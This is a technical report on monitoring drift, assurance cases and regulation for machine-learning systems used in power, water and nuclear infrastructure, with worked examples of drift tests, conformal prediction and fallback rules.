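| The model | The supplier installs a new version overnight | Records of versions and settings |

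A company needs all three monitors. A distribution test would probably miss the lubricant's effect, because few machines are failing at any time and the overall pattern of vibration would barely change.

Errors can rise because of concept drift, a failed sensor, inputs outside the training data, or a faulty supplier update. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers small local power grids, describes rising error as the sign of concept drift and a signal to retrain or adjust the model, but retraining could make the problem worse if a sensor has failed. ERCOT separates errors in its weather forecasts from errors in its demand models by rerunning the models each month with the weather that actually occurred. If the published forecasts get worse and these "backcasts" do not, the weather forecasts are at fault and retraining the demand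 model would not help.

### Testing the inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the generator company divides the vibration readings in its training data into four bands, each holding a quarter of the readings, then sorts this month's readings into the same bands.

| Vibration | Training data | This month | Training, running total | This month, running total | Gap |
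|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap at the band edges is 0.20, though the full test checks every value. If nothing has changed and the training set is large, the gap will exceed about 1.36 ÷ √n only 5 per cent of the time, where n is the number of independent new readings. If all 720 hourly readings were independent, the limit would be 0.05 and a gap of 0.20 would indicate a change. But vibration varies little from one hour to the next, so the readings are not independent. If the month's data are equivalent to only 30 independent readings, the limit is 0.25 and the same gap is within it.

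The population stability index uses the same bands. For each band, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds the results. Here the total is 0.23. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, but these limits do not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

Either test will raise many harmless alerts. A company that tests 100 unchanged inputs at the 5 per cent level should expect about five alerts each time. A comparison of January with the whole year will mostly detect normal seasonal differences, and comparing January with earlier Januaries avoids this. Even a real shift may involve an input that hardly affects the model's output, so an alert is a reason to investigate but seldom enough reason to switch the model off.

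### Testing the errors

Control charts track errors over time. One kind, the cumulative sum chart, is good at finding small errors that persist. Suppose a demand forecast normally has no bias, and its daily error has a standard deviation of 100 MW. Each day, the software subtracts an allowance of 50 MW from the error (forecast minus actual) and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. If it exceeds 500 MW, the software raises an alarm.

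Suppose the daily errors over a week are 150, 80, −20, 200, 130, 170 and 160 MW. After subtracting 50 MW from each error, the running total is 100, 130, 60, 210, 290, 410 and 520 MW, so the alarm goes off on the seventh day. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 300 MW, would not have gone off, because no single error was that large.

If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the chart raises a false alarm about once every two and a half years and takes about ten days on average to detect a lasting bias of 100 MW. The three-standard-deviation alarm has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about 44 days to detect the same bias. Detecting forecasts that are too low requires a second chart with the signs reversed.

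ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. The user does not have to choose the window's length, but the method still needs many errors to detect a small change.

### When the truth arrives slowly

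A demand forecast gets a new score every hour, while a fault detector may get one a month. Suppose the detector's recall has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent, and the company investigates if the detector misses four or more of 14 confirmed faults. This rule catches the fall 88 per cent of the time, and would give a false alert 4 per cent of the time if recall were still 90 per cent. But at one confirmed fault a month, collecting 14 takes over a year. The company can act as soon as it confirms the fourth miss, but at 60 per cent recall that takes ten faults on average.

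Ten similar plants could pool their records and collect 14 faults in about six weeks. Pooling works if the cause of a fall in recall affects all the plants, as a supplier's update might. If recall has fallen at only one plant, pooled recall drops from 90 to 87 per cent, and the rule will probably not detect the change.

Recent results also tend to look too good. An inspection can confirm a correct alarm within days, but the company may learn of a missed fault only when the machine breaks down weeks later, so the latest faults on record are mostly ones the detector caught. If a system warns up to 90 days ahead, the company should wait 90 days before calculating recall. It can find misses sooner by inspecting a few randomly chosen machines that had no alarm, though most of these inspections will find nothing.

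### Warnings that do not wait for outcomes

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that outcomes are often missing while a system is running, so engineers use changes in its inputs and predictions as stand-ins for its accuracy. Several methods also estimate whether an individual prediction can be trusted.

The simplest method is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this while accounting for how inputs normally move together. Suppose a pump's speed and motor current have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5. If speed is 1.5 above and current 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither reading is unusual alone. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024), a paper from Idaho National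 Laboratory, proposes a reliability measure that combines variations of this distance with a decay function, partly to identify drift.

An input's distance from the training data does not guarantee any particular error rate. A model may work well on an unfamiliar input, and it may fail on a familiar one if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. With the new lubricant, for example, a failing generator would look similar to the healthy machines in the training data.

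Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This isn't guaranteed to work either, because models with similar training can make the same error. At the start of France's 2020 lockdown, every model in one comparison tended to overestimate demand.

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee. To get a 90 per cent range for a demand forecast, an engineer takes 99 past cases that the model did not train on and sorts the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 400 MW, the range extends 400 MW either side of the next forecast. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. However poor the model is, the new error therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90, which would put actual demand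 within the range.

Drift breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even without drift, the guarantee applies only on average, so misses can still be frequent on the hottest days.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the range after each outcome. If a is the share of misses that the method currently aims for, the update for a 90 per cent range is:

new a = a + γ × (0.10 − m)

Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.05, one miss lowers a from 0.10 to 0.055, and a second lowers it to 0.01, so the method then gives a 99 per cent range. Each success raises a by 0.005. Over a year of daily forecasts, the share of misses must be within about five percentage points of 10 per cent, however the data change.

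That guarantee again means little for any particular day, because the method can offset several misses in a heatwave with wide ranges in mild weather. After a third miss in a row, a would fall below zero and the method would have to give an infinitely wide range. That range is useless for scheduling power stations, but an operator can treat it as a trigger for the fallback. The adaptive method also needs outcomes quickly, so it suits demand forecasts much better than warnings of generator failure.

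### Drift in electricity demand

The best-documented case of sudden drift is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the kind of models that their employer, the power company EDF, relies on. They trained the models on data from 2012 to August 2019 and used observed temperatures, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the results. The table shows the average percentage error.

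| Forecast | Before lockdown (from September 2019) | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Simple time-series model | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model, continually adjusted | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with a sudden break set at 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month, and experts had to correct forecasts like these by hand. In northern Italy, the grid operator's average error rose to roughly four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021).

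Adding new data was not enough to repair the French model. A version that gave old and new observations equal weight still had an error of 4.81 per cent in the first month, because years of normal data outweighed a few weeks of lockdown data. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports a similar failure, in which one model's error stayed at 8.20 per cent after an update with new observations. The French models improved most when the researchers specified the date of the break and let the models change quickly from then on.

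Choosing that date takes judgement. In northern Italy, the restrictions of 23 February had no visible effect on total demand, while those of 9 March had a strong one. An operator who reset the model at the first announcement would have acted two weeks early.

An emergency correction to a model can also become outdated, so it needs a review date. Obst and colleagues adjusted one French model with data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's root mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses, was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's average error was 6.09 per cent, almost twice the standard model's.

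Rooftop solar causes slower drift. The panels reduce the demand that a grid operator sees, and the operator usually cannot measure their output directly. In New England, rooftop and other small-scale solar capacity grew from almost nothing before 2013 to nearly 6,000 MW in 2023. Knowland (2023), in *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting*, reports that midday forecasts lost disproportionately more accuracy than night-time ones, but gives no error figures.

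Once the New England operator added estimated solar output back into its records, the average daily demand curves for 2013 and 2023 had a similar shape. Much of the apparent change in customers' behaviour therefore came from solar output, which the model lacked as an input. One remedy Knowland describes is to train the model on the restored records and then subtract a separate solar forecast from its predictions. Simple retraining would have taught the model the panels' average effect, which is wrong on very sunny and very cloudy days.

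Average error can hide this kind of drift. WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD* compares three-hour-ahead forecasts over seven summers in Queensland, where peak rooftop solar output grew from about 1.5 to 5 gigawatts between 2018 and 2025. The largest errors occurred on the days of highest demand, and many summers had isolated forecasts that were more than 500 megawatts too low. Solar growth is probably not the only cause. The worst summer, 2023–24, was also the first with a strong El Niño after four years without one, and the forecasts improved somewhat the next year.

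Data centres are changing demand in a different way. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that they account for about 5 gigawatts, or 15 to 20 per cent, of demand on Dominion Energy's US network, and that temperature affects them relatively little outside summer. Suppose demand used to rise by 2 per cent for each degree the temperature fell. If a fifth of demand no longer responds to temperature, the total rises by only 1.6 per cent, and a model still based on the old figure will forecast too much demand on cold days. There is still little evidence of how this affects accuracy in practice. Boyd (2026) reports in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that PJM plans to publish a report each May on the accuracy of the data-centre part of its long-term forecast.

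### What organisations monitor

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 works on monitoring machine-learning systems, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from other sources such as company blogs, tool manuals and preprints. Of these, 45 aimed to detect a fall in performance. Only eight aimed to monitor with few or no labels, and only one aimed to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alerts.

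Academic works were more likely to cite safety violations as a reason for monitoring, while industry-oriented works cited declining performance and data drift about twice as often. Industry-oriented works also mentioned scarce labels nearly three times as often, and Naveed and colleagues suggest that academic researchers often assume labels will be available. The review shows what people write about, which may differ from what operators do. It excluded large language models and works that only describe a new drift test.

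Direct evidence from utilities is patchy. ERCOT publishes its demand forecast errors every month for three forecast ranges, along with the backcasts, so outsiders can follow its performance. In Western Australia, a government review, Energy Policy WA's *Operational Forecasting in the WEM Review* (2025), found room for improvement in more basic practices. It proposed that the Australian Energy Market Operator document how its forecasting model works, review how it manages changes to the model, and publish accuracy figures. Without such documentation, engineers may not be able to tell whether demand or the model has changed.

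### Deciding when to fall back

The written claim already includes a response for when the system misses its threshold, and the operator should add one for each kind of alert. The table shows one possible rule for the generator-warning system, with invented limits.

| Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The version or settings differ from the approved record | Software, automatically | Restore the approved version |
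| More than 5% of a machine's readings in a week are far from the training data | Maintenance engineer | Return that machine to scheduled inspections |
| Four misses among the last 14 confirmed faults | Maintenance manager and an engineer from outside the project | Return the whole fleet to scheduled inspections |
| A missed fault that injured someone or could have | Shift supervisor, immediately | Return the whole fleet to scheduled inspections and investigate |

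Suspending the system should be easier than restarting it, because a week of unnecessary inspections takes some labour, but relying on a failed detector for that long could destroy a generator. Any shift supervisor should be able to suspend the system without permission, while restarting it should require approval from someone who is not responsible for the project's success.

A model that has become less accurate may still be better than the method it replaced. During the French lockdown, switching from the standard model to the simple time-series model would have raised the average error from 4.83 to 5.44 per cent. For forecasts, the operator should therefore run the old method alongside the new one and switch when the old method has done better over a set period. If both are failing, as in March 2020, people have to correct the forecast by hand and hold more reserve. A system that controls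 equipment needs a stricter rule, under which the fallback must take over as soon as the equipment nears a safety limit.

The old method also has to remain usable. If the generator company stops all scheduled inspections, its mechanics will lose practice and it may sell the instruments they used. Keeping five of the 50 generators on the old schedule would preserve the skill, reveal some faults that the model missed, and show how well the old method works under present conditions.

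### Retraining and suppliers' updates

Retraining can fix drift, but the retrained model needs the same staged tests as any other new version. The company should run the archived tests on data from before and after the change, and list any past failures that the old version caught and the new one misses. Engineers must also recalculate everything that depended on the old model or its training data, including the alarm threshold, the reference for distribution tests and the errors used for conformal prediction. If the output looks different to operators, the company should repeat the simulator test of their decisions.

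US electricity companies must already follow rules written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) when they change important computer systems. NERC's standard on configuration changes, now in force as CIP-010-4, requires companies to keep a baseline record of operating systems or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, network ports and security patches. They must authorise any change from that baseline and update the record within 30 days.

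NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the next version, replaces the baseline list with a requirement that companies authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain cyber security controls. The federal energy regulator approved the new version on 19 March 2026 in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Companies may adopt it earlier. Ontario's grid operator also lists 1 July 2028 in IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

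Neither version of CIP-010 requires a company to check that a model still performs well. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's post, warns that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without altering the CIP-010 baseline, and that a new feature or data source may bypass a utility's change process. The new version closes only part of this gap. If a retrained fault detector starts to miss more failures but every security control works as before, CIP-010-5 does not require the company to detect the decline. Many machine-learning tools also fall outside the standard, because it covers only systems with a high or medium impact on the main power grid, and their associated equipment.

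The standard's steps are still a good model for a utility's own rule, as the table shows.

| Step | What CIP-010-5 requires for security controls | An equivalent for model performance |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Approve changes that alter a control's behaviour | Approve new model files, training data, thresholds, instructions and data sources |
| Test first | For high-impact systems, test the change safely and record how any test environment differs from the live one | Test on archived data, then in shadow mode |
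| Check the source | Verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it, where the supplier provides a way to do so | Do the same for the model file |
| Check afterwards | Confirm that the controls still work, or correct or reverse the change | Compare the new version with the old one, and restore the old one if it does better |

Sealed equipment may be harder to govern. The new standards allow an exception when a system cannot perform a required action, and NERC gives the example of a "black box" device with few settings. A company that uses the exception must choose an equally effective alternative. FERC was concerned that companies could use the exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports. A device with a built-in model could raise the same problem.

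When a model runs on a supplier's computers, a utility depends on its contract for control over updates. It should ask for notice of every update, the right to stay on a fixed version during testing, and a way to return to the previous version. It can also check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same 200 test inputs every day and comparing the answers with stored ones. If the model normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, a single difference is enough reason to investigate. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the utility should instead track the share of correct answers on a control chart.

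## Assembling the case for reliance, and where current practice falls short

After a few months of use, an operator may have calibration certificates, test scores, simulator results and drift charts, each held by a different department. Someone has to decide whether together they justify relying on the system. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It includes a claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects the two, the assumptions behind that reasoning, and any remaining doubts.

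It is easy to leave out the argument that connects test results to the conclusion that a system can be relied on. A test report might show that a leak detector found 88 of 100 test leaks and conclude that the company can rely on it. The report would still need to explain which decision the detector supports, why 88 is enough for that decision, and why the test leaks resemble real ones.

### An assurance case for a leak detector

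In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building such arguments called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces one part of the argument. The York team designed it for safety requirements, but a utility can use the same stages to support a claim about its service.

Suppose a water company sends crews with listening equipment along every iron main in a city once a week. It has bought a leak detector and wants to patrol every two weeks instead. It claims that leaks will then run for less time, on average, than they do now.

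If patrols find every leak they pass, a leak runs for an average of 3.5 days with weekly patrols and 7 days with fortnightly ones. If the detector finds a share r of leaks within a day and patrols find the rest, the new average is at most:

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 7 days

This is below 3.5 days when r is above 58 per cent, so the company requires 70 per cent to leave a margin. The requirement depends on the decision. If patrols were monthly and the detector found 70 per cent of leaks, the average would be about 5.2 days, which is worse than the present arrangement.

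| AMLAS stage | What the company has to show | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The requirement fits the decision about patrols | The calculation above | An average over leaks ignores how much water each one loses |
| Model requirements | The detector must find 70% of leaks within a day and raise no more alarms than crews can investigate | Crew rosters and repair costs | Crews may have less time during a drought |
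| Data | The records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Calibration certificates; labels checked by a second engineer | Leaks that nobody found are missing |
| Model learning | The developers had good reasons for their choices | A log of every version they tried; a comparison with a simple pressure alarm | The best of many versions may have been lucky |
| Verification | The detector meets the requirement in tests its developers have not seen | 88 of 100 simulated leaks found within a day, including 18 of 20 in frost | An open hydrant may be easier to detect than a cracked pipe |
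| Deployment | The detector works in the control room, and staff will notice if it stops working | A trial in shadow mode; monthly hydrant tests; a written trigger for returning to weekly patrols | An update could change the model between tests |

Crews simulate the leaks by opening hydrants at random places and times. Finding 88 of 100 supports a claim of at least 81 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The detection rate in frost was higher, at 90 per cent, but because there were only 20 tests, it supports a claim of at least 72 per cent. Both lower bounds are above the required 70 per cent, so the company can keep the fortnightly schedule in winter.

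The company can use the last column to decide what to investigate next. To check whether hydrants are a fair test, it can record how many of the leaks that patrols find had gone undetected for more than a day. Some leaks may be too quiet for either the detector or the crews to hear. They would run just as long under weekly patrols, so the comparison still holds, but they would undermine a claim that the company finds nearly all its leaks.

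### The dispute over assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a belief and overlook evidence against it. People asked to argue that a system is safe will usually find a way to do so. She recommended that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

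The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had recently prepared its safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

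There is also little evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Britain required safety cases, a type of assurance case, for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But it also changed the regulator and other safety rules, so nobody can tell how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of a useful method. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases", and having people who knew the aircraft write them. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, addresses confirmation bias by having authors search for "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false) and record how they dealt with each one. Defenders can also point out that little trial evidence supports the main alternative, checking a system against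 a list of rules.

The criticism applies most strongly when the people who want to use the system also write and approve its case. The water company could give a second team the time and authority to refute the claim. That team might open hydrants near noisy roads, or on sections where a plastic repair muffles the sound. If the team cannot make the detector miss more than 30 per cent of leaks, that would support the claim more than another 100 routine tests would.

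### Putting a number on trust in a nuclear system

Some researchers go further and calculate how confident an operator should be in the top claim. In *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024) did this for NAMAC, a research system that recommends actions to the operators of an advanced nuclear reactor.

NAMAC uses neural networks as "digital twins", models that imitate the reactor. One network estimates conditions that no sensor measures, such as peak fuel temperature. Another predicts what will happen if operators take a particular action. A checker later compares that prediction with the reactor's estimated state. If the two differ too much, or if the reactor has entered conditions outside the training data, the checker calls for a shutdown.

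Wang and colleagues assessed the system twice, once for how its developers had built it and once for how it would behave in use. For the first assessment, they rated the evidence as high, medium or low, converted these ratings to 100, 70 or 20 per cent belief, and then took weighted averages.

| What they assessed | Weight | Ratings | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the reactor simulator | 40% | Two medium, two low | 45% |
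| Training of the networks | 30% | One medium, one high | 85% |
| Assessment of the networks | 20% | Two low | 20% |
| Requirements for the networks | 10% | None; assumed to be adequate | 100% |

The weighted average for the networks is 57.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the system's overall structure was adequate and reached a final belief of 70 per cent that NAMAC can give correct recommendations. This implies a weight of about 30 per cent for the structure. About 37 of the 70 percentage points therefore come from two things they assumed without assessing.

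The conversion from words to percentages was also a matter of judgement. If medium meant 50 per cent and low meant 10, the final figure would be about 63 per cent. Averaging, like a composite trust score, can hide a low rating. NAMAC scored 70 per cent even though the testing of the whole system was rated low.

The second assessment, for a moment when every check passes, multiplies the confidence in six assumptions:

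0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.79

The two values of 0.9 represent confidence in the checker's limits, which experts had chosen for a demonstration and nobody had fully validated. If the values ranged from 0.8 to 1, as in Wang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the result would vary from about 63 to 98 per cent. The calculation also assumes that NAMAC can detect failed sensors, although its developers had not yet added that ability.

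The two assessments also share a weakness that neither number reflects. The networks were trained on data from a simulator whose peak fuel temperatures nobody had compared with experiments. During operation, the checker compares one network's estimate of that temperature with another network's prediction. If the simulator is wrong, both networks may have learned the same error, in which case the checker would not detect it. Wang and colleagues leave the interaction between the two assessments to future work.

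Neither 70 nor 79 per cent is a measured success rate, so an operator should not use them as one. The ratings behind them are more useful, because they show which work to do first. For NAMAC, the first tasks are validating the simulator, measuring the networks' uncertainty, and testing the whole system. A regulator should ask for those ratings and the list of assumptions, since it cannot work out either from the final number alone.

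### What operators must do and what they are only advised to do

In the United States, most guidance on machine learning in infrastructure is voluntary. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners, quoted in earlier sections, has four principles: operators should understand AI, consider whether it suits their OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The generator example contains targets, but only for a fictional company. The guidance also states that AI standards fit office IT better than OT.

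NIST has begun work on more specific guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a general method for finding and reducing the risks of AI, and a "profile" adapts the framework to a particular field. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which is meant to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from a system. Its subjects include fail-safe operation, testing, and "graceful degradation", which means losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once.

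The note is an early step, since NIST is still asking operators to report gaps in existing guidance and sources of confusion. NIST invites them to join a mailing list and promises informal discussions, but its page on the note gives no publication date for the profile. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. The changes NIST announced that month for its OT security guide do not mention AI.

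Functional-safety standards are stricter, but they predate most modern machine learning. IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), applies where a law, regulator or contract requires it. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above, but contains little guidance on other uses of machine learning.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three such uses. AI can perform the safety function itself, a conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design a safety function. The learned pump controller with a pressure switch is an example of the second. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements.

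A successor, TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as unchanged, with specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements", so it would give buyers something definite to cite in a contract. *Part 3*, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

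The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A system that forecasts demand would usually fall outside this category too, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a power cut.

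The EU AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level and how they measured it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and it lets suppliers of most infrastructure systems assess their own compliance.

Operators will also have to wait for these duties to take effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as most of those in water and energy networks. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

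Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, goes further than any of these. A site licence requires the operator to produce safety cases and have them assessed. For software in safety systems, the regulator expects the supplier to show that it developed the software well and, separately, a team independent of the supplier to check the finished product and its tests. Guidance limits reliability claims for such software to no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, however good the test results are.

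This approach would be hard to apply to a large neural network, because reviewers can't check its millions of learned values the way they check written code. Nuclear operators therefore have a strong reason to keep machine learning in an advisory role and leave the safety function to simpler equipment. That restriction is probably right for a reactor's shutdown system but would be excessive for a water company's patrol schedule.

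| Source of rules | Is it binding? | Does it set a performance limit? | Does it require independent checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | No | No | No |
| NIST profile | No | Not yet written | Not yet written |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | No | No |
| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Yes, for the whole safety function | Yes, with more independence at higher SILs |
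| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for most infrastructure systems | No; suppliers state their own accuracy | Not for most infrastructure systems |
| British nuclear licensing | Yes | Yes, a limit on claims for software | Yes |

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners to use in assessing banks' use of AI. It covers testing, performance monitoring, suppliers and independent challenge. Regulators of other critical infrastructure, such as water or energy, could give their existing inspectors a similar list without first agreeing on a pass mark.

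### Where practice falls short

US agencies have struggled even to estimate the risks. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the first AI risk assessments that agencies had prepared for critical infrastructure sectors. All of the assessments described uses of AI, but none fully measured risk by combining how likely a harm was with how severe it would be. Without that, the agencies could not properly match precautions to risks. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its instructions to the agencies, and the department agreed.

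President Trump revoked the executive order behind those assessments in January 2025. The joint guidance that followed in December lists ten kinds of AI risk, with the possible effects and precautions for each, but gives no likelihoods. It is useful as a checklist, but an operator cannot use it to decide whether model drift deserves more of the budget than false alarms.

Likelihoods are missing partly because field data are scarce. Most studies of machine learning in power-system protection rely on simulation, as NAMAC does. Utilities have relevant records but seldom publish enough for an outsider to calculate a failure rate.

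There are no agreed performance thresholds either, and a single national figure would be a poor remedy because the performance required depends on how a system is used. The leak detector above must find 58 per cent of leaks for one patrol schedule and far more for another. Operators could instead agree on how to report performance. Industrial intrusion detectors alone are assessed with 186 measures and variants, so a regulator that demanded "90 per cent" would first have to specify which measure it meant.

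The review by Gopinath and colleagues found that checks on data before training also have too little connection with checks during operation. NAMAC's developers, for example, knew that the evidence for the simulated fuel temperatures was weak, but they did not adjust the run-time checker's limits to account for this. A practical remedy is to give every weakness in the training data its own run-time response. If the archive contains only three winter failures, the system could send every winter warning to an engineer for review.

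### Incident reports and supplier disclosure

Much of what is known about rare failures in aviation comes from compulsory accident and incident reports. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures, and no general requirement for users of AI to monitor it after deployment. Europe's AI Act includes such duties for high-risk systems. As adopted, it gives suppliers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

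NIST is studying the problem and held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility as areas for future work. These are basic parts of any reporting system, so a national one probably won't exist soon.

Existing incident reports could fill part of the gap sooner. US pipeline companies already tell their regulator whether leak-detection software was running during a spill and whether it helped find the leak. The 2012 study of leak detection depended on those answers. Regulators could add similar questions to reports of power cuts, burst mains and train delays, asking whether a learned model was in use, which version it was, and what it recommended. The reports would still exclude near misses, which are more common than accidents and often just as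 instructive.

Operators also depend on what suppliers choose to tell them. CISA advises them to obtain several things by contract:

- an explanation of every AI feature and where its model runs
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product
- notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- control over whether the supplier may train models on the operator's data
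- the ability to turn AI features off

The third item would be the most valuable for measurement, because a supplier with 100 customers will usually learn of a rare fault before any one of them does. But suppliers have reasons not to share what they know. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its product's limits reveals its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and opposing lawyers, while a rival that publishes little does not. A large electricity company may have the bargaining power to insist on disclosure, but a small waterworks that buys a standard product probably does not.

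### The argument for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and won't pay extra for good ones, so suppliers have little reason to improve. The comparison fits the market for industrial detectors fairly well, because a detector with a high advertised F1 may not work.

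The proposal has three further strengths. It would assess the deployed system, including its users and safeguards, whereas most current tests assess only the model. It would require evidence of benefit as well as of the absence of harm, consistent with the definition of effectiveness used here. Finally, an outside body would make the judgement, which matters because companies can cut or reorganise their internal safety teams without outsiders noticing.

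A certificate for a model cannot replace a test at the site. With Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, an alert threshold certified at one health system would have been misleading at another. A certificate would also have to expire when the supplier changed the model. The case for certification rests largely on comparisons with healthcare, sustainability and security, where certified products often change more slowly than software does.

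Organisations with the skills, equipment and independence to do such work are also few. The clearest outside tests in this field came from institutions such as Michigan's university hospital and the insurers' road-safety institute, which, unlike a small utility, have their own funding and access to data. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists differences in resources among its findings. Utilities could reduce the cost by sharing a test site and a set of fault recordings, with each adding a short trial on its own network.

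### The case against early mandates

Many engineers and companies would object that infrastructure does not need special rules for machine learning. The law already holds the operator responsible for the result, whatever tool it uses. With some exceptions, a British electricity network that leaves customers without power for too long owes them compensation, whether the cause was a storm or a faulty model. US pipeline operators must follow the same guidance on leak-detection software whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them from data. This approach lets each company choose the best tool and gives it a financial reason to test the tool properly.

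An early mandate can also lock in a bad method. If a regulator in 2020 had required intrusion detectors to reach an F1 of 0.9 under the scoring method popular at the time, a detector that raised alarms at random would have passed on the best-known water-treatment data. Suppliers would have optimised for that test, and the regulator might have needed years to replace it. But if NESO's estimate for its solar forecast is right, a two-year approval process would have cost about £60 million in lost savings without making anyone safer.

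These objections are strong for forecasts and other tools whose errors soon become visible, but weaker for rare and severe failures, because a penalty comes only after the harm. After the Merrimack Valley explosions, the gas company pleaded guilty to breaking a federal safety law and paid a criminal fine of $53 million. The law already applied before the explosions, but it had not made the company control the risk. Liability also falls mainly on the operator, while the supplier often has the information that could prevent the failure.

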